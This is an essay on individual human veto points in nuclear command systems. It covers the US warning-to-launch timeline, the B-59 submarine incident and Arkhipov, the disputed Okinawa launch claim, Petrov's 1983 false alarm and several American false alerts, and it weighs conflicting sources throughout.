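# Individual human veto points in military command systems and how institutions remove them

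## The chain from warning to launch, and where a person can stop it

A veto point is a place in a chain of command where one person's refusal, silence or contrary report can stop an action. Armed forces normally want few of them, because a commander cannot make plans that depend on subordinates who might not act. With nuclear weapons, a mistaken order could kill millions of people and nobody could take it back, so an officer who balks might be the last safeguard. But an enemy who expected officers to balk might think a surprise attack worth the risk.

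This tension is usually called the always/never dilemma. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), an introduction to the US system from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate a nuclear weapon by accident or without the president's authority. Measures that serve one requirement can weaken the other. For example, an extra lock guards against an unauthorised launch, but it can also jam and prevent an authorised one.

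Popular accounts credit a few individuals inside such a chain with stopping a catastrophe, or trying to. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov supposedly talked the captain of the submarine B-59 out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged a satellite alarm of incoming American missiles to be false and reported it as false. In 1944 and 1945, some scientists and officials of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, quit or argued against using the bomb on Japanese cities. Arkhipov intervened at the point of firing, Petrov at the point of detection, and the Manhattan Project's objectors before any launch order.

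A person has a formal veto when the rules let them stop an action, and a de facto veto when their position, knowledge or physical access lets them stop it. In the United States, the president holds the one clear formal veto, because only he may order nuclear use and he may always decline. Neither his military leaders nor Congress can overrule his order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Everyone below him has at most a de facto veto, plus the general duty of soldiers to refuse an unlawful order. That duty resembles a formal veto under the rules, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

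### Five steps, and who acts at each

The United States has released more about its nuclear command system than any other nuclear power (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*), so the chain is easiest to follow there. It has five steps: detection, assessment, decision, transmission and execution.

Infrared satellites automatically detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile about a minute after launch, according to the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). (Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of keeping nuclear forces on high alert.) The data go at once to several places, including NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. No single officer can withhold the warning, because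 colleagues elsewhere have the same data.

People take over at the assessment stage. By about minute four, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is under way. They consider the sensor data alongside intelligence and world events. The procedure also calls for what the military calls dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But ground radars cannot detect missiles from Russia until roughly ten minutes after launch, so the teams must make their first confidence report without them.

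If confidence is medium or high, the president hears of the alarm between minutes four and nine. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's report for the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with a former STRATCOM commander. It describes a conference that normally adds more senior people as the alarm survives each review. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately.

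The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the threat and on a menu of prepared strikes. Other advisers join the call if anyone can reach them in time, but they speak only if the president asks for their views. The president may choose one of the strikes, ask for another option if time allows, or wait. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that he has less than ten minutes for all of this, and Blair's schedule leaves about seven. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

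To send a launch order, the president first reads out a code that proves his identity. Officers at the Pentagon command centre then turn his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the war plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for this and Blair about two. Mistakes can happen at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

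Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes, then unlock and fire the missiles. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives. Their crews vote by turning keys, and two crews out of five are enough to launch. Submarines take longer. Knight-Boyle puts the time at about 15 minutes, while Brown and Lewis give 12 in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

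### Refusing, withholding and reporting

A person can break this chain by refusing an order, by withholding a step, or by reporting that an alarm is false.

An officer who refuses an order openly rejects a decision already made by someone with authority, which is disobedience unless the order is unlawful. Even officers who defend the American system describe something softer than a flat refusal. Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected launch order should ask for more information and find out why the conversation was taking place at all, rather than say "no".

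Withholding a step, such as turning a key, formatting a message or passing on a call, is a quieter way to stop a launch. It works only if nobody else can perform that step, and the designers of the US system have gone to great lengths to make sure that somebody can. If the Pentagon command centre does not send the order, STRATCOM headquarters or a command aircraft can. If the underground launch centres fail, another aircraft can fire the land-based missiles. Many people used to assume that the secretary of defence could stop a launch by not passing the order on. Wellerstein reports that most have since dropped this assumption, partly because William Perry, a former secretary, confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary.

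An officer who reports an alarm as false acts earlier, before anyone has made a decision, and is doing the job rather than disobeying. That makes this by far the easiest of these acts for an institution to tolerate, and perhaps for a person to perform. It can remove the reason for an order to retaliate, but it can't stop a president who wants to strike without any alarm.

### When a state means to fire back

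How much the decision of the officer at minute four matters depends on the state's posture. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack, as Russian military experts commonly use the term, means firing after commanders have confirmed the first explosions but while warheads are still arriving. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive.

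US documents use these terms inconsistently and often call launch on warning "launch under attack". *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon that Congress had demanded, avoids both phrases and uses "employ before destruction" instead.

Launch on warning began as a compromise between striking first and absorbing a Soviet first strike before responding. In the late 1950s Pentagon planners would not accept a strategy of absorbing the first strike, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Striking first would have required advance knowledge of Soviet intentions that the United States was unlikely to have. Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed in 1959 that sensors able to detect missiles taking off would give enough time to fire American missiles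 before Soviet ones destroyed them.

The table sets Blair's schedule for a Russian attack beside the evidence that would be available at each point.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Evidence to hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles | Satellite data |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence | Satellite data, intelligence |
| 4–10 | The president joins the call and hears the options | The same |
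| 10–17 | Radars see the missiles; the president deliberates | Satellite and radar data |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order; the Pentagon sends it | The same |
| 20–27 | Crews unlock and fire land-based missiles | The same |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads arrive | Explosions, or none |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire | Damage reports |

Under launch on warning, the president must decide by about minute 17, and everything he knows by then has come from sensors and the people who interpret them. A warning officer who judges the alarm false at minute four may keep it from ever reaching him. If the president waits ten minutes longer, he can recognize a false alarm because nothing has exploded, but a real attack may have wrecked most of the silos and possibly his means of giving orders. If he retaliates with a second strike hours or days later, a sensor officer could be wrong for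 hours without starting a war, and the people whose cooperation matters are those who keep communications working and those stationed with the surviving weapons.

Shorter missile flights reduce the time for the early steps most. The Congressional Research Service notes that missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in about half the 30 minutes a missile from Russia needs. Blair's schedule takes 22 minutes to get the first American missile out of its silo. Launching on warning of a submarine attack would therefore require cutting time from the schedule, most obviously from the wait for radar and the president's time to think.

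Analysts disagree about how much the United States depends on launch on warning. Blair (2007) described the American and Russian systems as geared to it, with a decision process so automatic that it amounted to "going to war by checklist". Chambers and colleagues reply that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Submarines at sea would survive an attack, so a president could wait, and every past false warning of a missile attack was recognised as false before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chambers and colleagues still want to keep the option, because they think Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if American missiles might already have been launched before it lands.

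These positions are closer than they sound. A government can plan not to rely on a quick launch and still maintain the systems for one and rehearse using them, and a president under pressure will be using those systems. No false warning has led to a launch, which is evidence that the filter works. But much of that filter consists of people deciding whether to believe what is on a screen, so the record hardly shows that their judgement is unimportant.

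### What makes a veto effective

Four conditions seem to determine whether a person at a veto point can do much good, though no doctrine lists them. The person needs the ability to stop the action, information independent of the thing being checked, time to use that information, and a willingness to accept the personal consequences of refusing.

A missile crew that receives a launch order has little power to stop the launch, since other crews can outvote it. Its information is even more limited. The codes in its safe let it check only that the order is authentic, so it might catch a forged order but has almost no way to catch an authentic one based on a mistake, such as a false report of an attack. The crew has about two minutes to act, and military law requires its members to follow lawful orders.

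The warning team is better placed to stop the chain. Its duties include reporting low confidence honestly, so its members should face little penalty for doing so, at least in principle. The team can keep an alarm from reaching the president, although staff at other centres have the same data and may interpret it differently. Its main weakness is a lack of independent information. At minute four it has no radar track to compare with the satellite data, only intelligence and a sense of what a real attack should look like.

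Officers would have more time if the president started the process himself, with no missiles in the air. They could ask questions and call a conference, and they would know from their own screens that nobody was attacking. But they would have no sure way to stop him. Wellerstein read officials' 2017 Senate testimony as showing that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with an insistent president, and Blair thought that nobody could veto such an order. Kehler considers the scenario about as unlikely as any, and trusts that the officers' questions would bring out whether there is a case for nuclear use. His confidence depends on officers being willing to delay their commander-in-chief at the risk of their careers, and nobody can tell from an organisation chart how many would do so.

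## Submarine B-59 and the officer beside the weapon

Valentin Savitsky, the captain of B-59, probably called for the submarine's nuclear torpedo in a moment of panic, and Vasily Arkhipov probably calmed him down. In the usual version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov alone refused. But the writers who describe this rule cite no order that contains it, and the crew member whose account started the story describes no vote. The witnesses even disagree about whether the submarine was underwater or on the surface at the time.

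### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay, in the Soviet Arctic, on the night of 1 October 1962 for Mariel, Cuba, where the Soviet Navy planned to base them. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) puts the warhead's yield at 15 kilotons, while a passage from Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), gives 10. Either would have been enough to sink several ships. When a Soviet submarine fired a 20-kiloton test torpedo into an anchorage in 1957, the blast destroyed two target destroyers and several other vessels. The American commanders hunting the submarines did not know they carried nuclear torpedoes.

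President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on 22 October. Two days later the US Navy issued a procedure under which its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface on an easterly course. The State Department sent the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but it may never have reached the boats. The captains told interviewers they never received it, according to the National Security Archive. But Peter Huchthausen, an American veteran of the hunt who later wrote a book about it, reports that Moscow relayed the notice on 25 October. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), points out that B-59 eventually surfaced on exactly the recommended course and speed, though he allows that this could be coincidence.

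Aircraft found B-59 on 25 October and again early on the 27th. Planes, helicopters and destroyers from the carrier *Randolph*'s group then tracked it for most of the day. Komarov counts at least 15 practice depth charges dropped by the destroyers within an hour and a half that afternoon. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, said it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody pounded it with a sledgehammer. By his account, in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. Savitsky could not contact Moscow.

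B-59 surfaced in the dark because it had run out of power. The destroyers' crews logged different times for this, between 20:24 and 20:52. According to their logs, aircraft immediately began lighting up and photographing the submarine.

Arkhipov described the next few minutes in a 1997 talk at a Moscow conference, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights so bright that they hurt the eyes, and more than 300 cannon shells. Drent does not believe the planes fired, because the Tracker aircraft involved carried no guns and their crews reported no firing. But Neptune aircraft were also there, and Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the destroyer *Cony*, remembered one dropping incendiary devices to trigger its cameras. According to Peace News's summary of Plokhy's book,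 the same plane also fired tracer bullets. Whatever the noise was, men who had just climbed out of a dark hull could easily have taken it for an attack.

### Who saw what

Savitsky and Arkhipov were on the bridge with a signalman. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, and the other men who have described the incident were below deck or on another submarine.

| Witness | Where he was | When he puts the nuclear order | How it ended |
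|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, radio-intercept officer | Below deck | Underwater, after a loud explosion | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted two officers and surfaced |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer | Below deck | On the surface, during the overflights | Arkhipov saw an American ship signalling and cancelled the dive |
| Viktor Mikhailov, navigation officer | Below deck | Confirms an order; retellings differ on the timing | Savitsky did not fire |
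| Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4 | Another submarine | On the surface | Arkhipov called Savitsky back and calmed him |
| Arkhipov, brigade chief of staff | On the bridge | Mentions no such order | The captain's sight returned and he saw that the plane was firing wide |

In the best-known account, Orlov says that a blast stronger than the others made Savitsky furious. The captain summoned the officer assigned to the nuclear torpedo, told him to ready it, and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then regained control of himself, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not say that Arkhipov refused anything, or what either man advised.

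Leonenko describes two separate orders. Before the submarine surfaced, Savitsky sent him to the stern compartment to ready the tubes there, which held conventional homing torpedoes for self-defence. The torpedo crew froze. A petty officer named Kalita told Leonenko that this meant war, and that they ought to be at home, where their fiancées were waiting. Leonenko swore at them, and they obeyed. It was the clearest protest from the lower ranks that evening, and it delayed the captain's order by only a few moments.

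In Leonenko's account, the nuclear order came later. With the aircraft roaring overhead, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for tubes 1 and 2 to be made ready. Tube 1 held the nuclear torpedo. But the signalman had got stuck in the hatchway with his searchlight, and Savitsky could not get past him. Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was signalling B-59 by lamp and cancelled the dive. B-59 replied that it was a Soviet ship and told the Americans to stop their provocations.

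Ketov told much the same story in a 2012 interview, according to the National Security Archive (2022), and added that Savitsky's command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. His account is only partly independent, because he was on a different boat. *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* (Krulwich, 2016) reports that both Ketov and Arkhipov's widow heard the story from Arkhipov.

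Accounts differ on whether Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo once or twice. Peace News says that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all remember a nuclear order underwater, but in Leonenko's memoir, as Komarov quotes it, the underwater order concerns the conventional torpedoes in the stern. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy, also describes a nuclear order before surfacing. It quotes Leonenko telling his men to prepare the equipment for firing, but those seem to be the words he used to the stern crew. Orlov may have made the same mistake in 1962 if he heard that the captain wanted torpedoes ready and assumed he meant the nuclear one. Leonenko is the better witness here because he handled the torpedoes himself. Still, he was writing decades later, when Orlov's version was already famous, and by his own account the noise on deck was drowning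 out voices in the control room.

Arkhipov's talk is the hardest to interpret. A 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's story had angered him, and he called it part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He never used the word "nuclear" except when quoting the article's headline. Instead, he said that the captain *could* have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them. "That is war," he said. The National Security Archive reads this as implicit confirmation. That seems plausible, but Arkhipov also said that the dazzled captain was physically unable to give any orders, which is close to a denial. His memory was also imperfect. In the Russian text he says B-59 surfaced at dawn, but the American logs record it surfacing in the middle of the evening.

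Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, flatly denied the story in 2002. He argued that Savitsky could not have fired without orders, and that a junior officer like Orlov would not have been standing close enough to overhear him. The rules did require orders, but a frightened man could still have shouted a command he had no right to give. Komarov accepts that Savitsky may have called for tubes 1 and 2 in the heat of the moment, and credits Arkhipov with defusing the situation. His account is stronger evidence than another retelling by an admirer, because he has no wish to embarrass the Soviet Navy and complains at length about Western speculation.

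If Leonenko and Ketov are right, Arkhipov stopped an emergency dive by a captain who thought he was at war. For a nuclear explosion to follow, the crew would still have had to pass on the order, prepare the torpedo, flood the tube and aim. Any of these steps could have failed or given Savitsky time to think again. It is uncertain whether a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to general war, but the possibility is worrying. Komarov adds that even a conventional torpedo could have been disastrous. Soviet gunners had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba that morning, and sinking a destroyer the same night would probably have brought an armed response.

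### Did three officers have to agree?

The popular accounts disagree on what the rule was. In Krulwich's version, every captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on his boat. In The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, two officers were enough on the other boats, but B-59 needed three. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) also gives two as the normal number. The Arms Control Wonk review describes a compact among B-59's top three officers to vote, but notes that Plokhy does not confirm the vote.

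There is better evidence about the orders themselves, though it is not consistent either:

- Arkhipov quoted point 8 of the captain's written battle instructions. Conventional weapons required an order from the navy's commander-in-chief, or an armed attack on the submarine. He quoted nothing about nuclear weapons.
- Shumkov said that only the minister of defence could authorise a nuclear shot. The order would come by radio, a cipher clerk would decode it, and the political officer would check the result. Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who interviewed Orlov and many other veterans, also names the minister.
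- The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that the captains had *oral* instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Huchthausen has similar instructions in a scene with invented dialogue, which Drent finds less credible than Mozgovoi's version. Later in the same book a captain opens his sealed orders, and they match Mozgovoi.

Shumkov remembered at least one rule as stricter than it was on paper. He said that even conventional torpedoes needed an order from the commander-in-chief, and left out the exception for an armed attack. His account therefore does not settle what the captains believed about nuclear weapons. But nobody claims that the Americans put a hole in B-59, and even the reported oral instructions would not have allowed Savitsky to fire that night.

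None of these versions gives the chief of staff a vote. The three-officer rule may have grown out of Orlov's story, in which Savitsky consults two colleagues, and perhaps partly out of the political officer's real job of checking a decoded order, though this is a guess. A secret rule could still turn up in the Russian archives. Until one does, it makes more sense to treat Arkhipov's veto as de facto, because he had the standing to interrupt the captain and could see the signal lamp from where he was.

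According to Drent, a special officer accompanied each nuclear torpedo, and Krulwich writes that this guard stayed with it day and night. In Orlov's account, Savitsky orders this officer to make the torpedo ready. If that work needed his expertise, he had a de facto veto, arguably a stronger one than Arkhipov's. None of the accounts reports what he did or thought, and none mentions a coded lock that would have kept the torpedo unusable without a number from Moscow. As far as anyone has shown, the rule requiring Moscow's permission depended on the men on board choosing to obey it.

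### Why Arkhipov was on board

Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, though retellings often call him the flotilla's commander. He held the same rank as Savitsky, captain second rank. He was at sea because the four submarines were moving to a new base. The brigade commander came along and his staff officers were spread across the boats, as Drent explains. Nobody seems to have put Arkhipov on B-59 to oversee the torpedo, and a different distribution of the staff would have put him on another boat.

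Arkhipov was also unusually well suited to be there. The year before, he had survived the reactor accident on the submarine K-19, which exposed him to high levels of radiation and killed many of his crewmates. He was also lucky, because if the signalman had got through the hatch faster, Savitsky might have been below and diving before anyone read the American signal.

The other three boats also had captains, political officers and torpedo guards, and they carried other members of the brigade staff, including the brigade commander on one of them. They may also have had a senior officer who could calm the captain down. But if the three-officer rule is a myth, no rule on any of the four boats required the captain to listen to that officer.

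Two of these boats also had frightening encounters. According to Huchthausen, an over-eager American sailor swung a gun mounting towards B-130 as it surfaced, and Shumkov prepared to fire torpedoes. The commanders later claimed that B-36 had narrowly escaped an American torpedo. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. None of them fired, which suggests that most captains did not need Arkhipov to restrain them. This evidence is limited, since there were only four boats, and on one of them the outcome seems to have depended on a blocked hatch.

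### Forty years of silence

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for a debriefing in Moscow the following month. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov probably wrote it, since he was to be the main presenter. The draft covers the weather, the mission, the overwhelming strength of the American forces and the alleged torpedo attack on B-36, but it doesn't mention any incident on B-59.

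The commanders had obvious reasons to leave it out, since an honest account would have exposed Savitsky and their superiors were unforgiving. According to Mozgovoi, when Marshal Grechko, who led the review, heard about the conditions on board, he smashed his glasses against the table and walked out. Komarov doubts that written proof of Savitsky's order will ever surface. Crews kept a rough log in pencil and destroyed it after a set period, and no captain would have let the final copy show that he had broken the rules on nuclear weapons.

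The story stayed private until the 1995 newspaper article. It became widely known only in 2002, with Mozgovoi's book and a conference in Havana that Orlov attended. The National Security Archive says the commanders tried to suppress it for almost 40 years.

The Americans had not known that the submarines they were dropping explosives around carried nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy had worried at the time that the Soviets might misread the charges, and what happened on B-59 was evidence that he was right, but the US Navy had no way of learning this. Arkhipov insisted that the Soviet navy had critically analysed the voyage. The lessons he listed concern how the Americans found the submarines and how easily the boats got away once they had recharged their batteries. Because the report left out B-59's worst few minutes, senior officers had much less reason to ask whether a captain out of radio contact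 should have a usable nuclear weapon, or whether somebody else on board should have to consent.

The silence also damaged the evidence, because by the time researchers could ask questions, Savitsky was dead or dying and the others were recalling a frantic evening from decades earlier.

### The Okinawa claim

The evidence for an American story from the same crisis is much weaker. John Bordne, a former US Air Force airman, said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 his crew on Okinawa received a correctly coded order to launch nuclear cruise missiles. Aaron Tovish publicized the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015. By Bordne's account, the senior launch officer, Captain William Bassett, became suspicious because the forces were not at their highest state of alert and most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett delayed the launch, queried the order, and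 then received an order to stand down.

Other veterans of the Okinawa missile units told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that this never happened. Bassett had died before the story came out. The Okinawa story depends almost entirely on Bordne, whereas several crew members witnessed the events on B-59, and American logs confirm the setting but not the order.

If the account is true, though, Bassett did something harder than Arkhipov did. The order had passed the only check a launch crew can normally make, so he would have had to reject it based on two facts from outside the message, the alert level and the target list.

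## False warnings from 1960 to 1983 and the officers who judged them

Stanislav Petrov's job included judging alarms. He was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. On 26 September 1983 he correctly reported that an alarm was false, which took some nerve. It is much more doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war, because several higher headquarters stood between him and any decision to launch, and Soviet forces would probably have waited for nuclear explosions before firing.

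### The night of 26 September

Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was sick, though its case study relies mostly on interviews he gave. The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and since 1981 the KGB had been looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

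*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the false alarm that Petrov faced, drawing on *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer had registered one American missile, with high reliability. The count then rose to five, and a new warning read "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's team began to panic.

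He first looked for a mistake. Readings from other satellites matched the original warning, and the console showed a 3, the highest reliability rating. Bad weather prevented a visual check. No radar had detected anything, but it was too early for that to mean much.

Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, all apparently from one base. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American attack, and a strike with five would leave the Soviet Union with nearly all the forces it needed to retaliate.

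The reliability rating added to Petrov's doubts, because he thought the system was technically unable to give its highest rating in those conditions. He was an engineer and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service, and Chatham House says that a dozen had already failed. Bruce Blair, who sometimes talked with Petrov, thought it mattered that nobody had trained Petrov to tick boxes and treat the computer's assessment as final, which would have encouraged automation bias.

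None of this proved that the alarm was false, and Petrov later said he had put the odds at 50/50. He telephoned his commanders to report a false alarm, then waited to find out whether he was right. Later assessments attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

Accounts usually say that Petrov received a reprimand instead of a medal. The National Park Service's page *Stanislav Petrov* says that he had exposed faults in the warning system and embarrassed his superiors, who denied him promotions and reassigned him, and that he retired early. Petrov gave a similar explanation in 2004. If the authorities had decorated him, he said, somebody would have had to take the blame, above all the academicians who had received billions to build the system. His treatment is unlikely to have encouraged his colleagues to question the computer.

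### What his superiors would have done without him

Petrov called his superiors about the alert, although popular accounts describe him as the last barrier before a Soviet launch. In Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball says Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Chatham House also says he acted in spite of standard procedures, but the procedure it describes, which comes from Hoffman, only required him to inform his supervisors. If he broke a rule, he probably did so by checking the alarm before he called or by telling his superiors what he thought of it.

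Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who helped Hoffman with some of his material, thinks the popular version exaggerates the stakes as well. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he accepts Petrov's account of the night and praises his decision. But he writes that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command, especially if it had counted more than one missile. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov's post, and Podvig is certain that somebody at one of these levels would have recognised the alarm as false.

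If no officer had judged the Soviet warning false, Podvig says, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which readies the forces and communications for a launch order. The Soviet Union had designed its forces for a second strike. In the 1980s it was working towards launch under attack, but under either approach its commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Podvig thinks geography ruled out launch on warning, even if Soviet leaders had wanted it.

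Chatham House also reports that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, but it treats the automatic alarm as an open question and quotes earlier work in which Podvig, Forden and Postol called it only "possible". Podvig's confidence that higher headquarters would have caught the error is harder to check. He told Korducki that false alarms were fairly common and that the Soviet military had procedures for verifying them, which makes it likely that headquarters would have caught this one. But in the first minutes the officers there were presumably looking at much the same satellite data as Petrov.

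Even if Podvig is right about all of this, Petrov's report could still have mattered. The automatic alarm indicated, at the system's highest confidence level, that five missiles were coming. Petrov, the officer closest to the satellite data, called his superiors and told them he did not believe it. If he had instead confirmed the attack, they would have had both the alarm and his confirmation, with only eight to 15 minutes for checks, by Chatham House's estimate. A preliminary command would have been more likely. It would not have launched a missile, but it would have removed one of the steps required for a launch, and American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces getting ready.

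Podvig writes of Petrov that "we simply don't know what would have happened if he kept silence", and he says the same about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Accounts differ on whether senior officials discussed the alarm that night. One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983, though Podvig suspects an error. Petrov probably made a dangerous misunderstanding less likely, at the first point where a person could do so. But he could only have "saved the world" if the Soviet Union had been ready to launch on warning, and it doesn't seem to have been.

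### The moon, a falling rocket and a simulated war

The main American false alarms are much better documented in official records, and they seldom have a single hero. The first came on 5 October 1960, five days after a new missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, began operating. Its signals bounced off the moon, and the system mistook the echoes for a possible missile threat. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

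In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD officer named Slemon calls off the alert after he asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is at the United Nations in New York. In a television re-creation described in Time's *Television Actuals*, the NORAD commander instead bases the decision on the computers, which showed no point of origin for the objects and predicted no impact points.

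*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions the missing impact points but not Khrushchev. It says that NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, both treated the alarm as false. Khrushchev's whereabouts may well have reassured people. But anyone at either headquarters could have noticed that the impact points were missing, so the outcome probably didn't depend on Slemon. The Air Force later filtered out echoes from the moon.

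A less famous false alarm is closer to the legend of an officer who bends the rules. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, into a conference call. A West Coast radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the duty officer "technically" should have started a more urgent conference, which would have included Brzezinski and the secretary of defence. The officers on duty considered doing so but apparently held off. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, explains that the radar had detected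 a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack, for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still call it the training-tape incident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, reported after months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

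Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped here, because the simulation looked like a Soviet attack, as intended. The staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that it was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But while the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either.

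Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, described the response in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officials at SAC and the Pentagon had their own direct feeds from the sensors and noticed the discrepancies in less than a minute. A conference of the command posts then judged the attack false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. So the check that worked was a procedure that depended on people at several desks reading different data and reporting what they saw.

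Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. He had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, and other accounts contradict him. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane certainly took off, though the president was not aboard.

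Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told a more frightening story, which he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the report, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

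If Gates's account is right, one of the president's closest advisers believed an attack was under way because an aide told him so, and stopped believing it when the same aide called back. The Soviet generals above Petrov would have depended on their subordinates in much the same way. But a mistaken report was more dangerous in Washington, because an American president could have launched before anything exploded.

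### The 46-cent chip

The false alarms of the following summer were easier to recognise. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages with zeros in place of the numbers of attacking missiles. When a 46-cent chip began to fail, some of the zeros turned into 2s at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May 1980. Nobody took any action.

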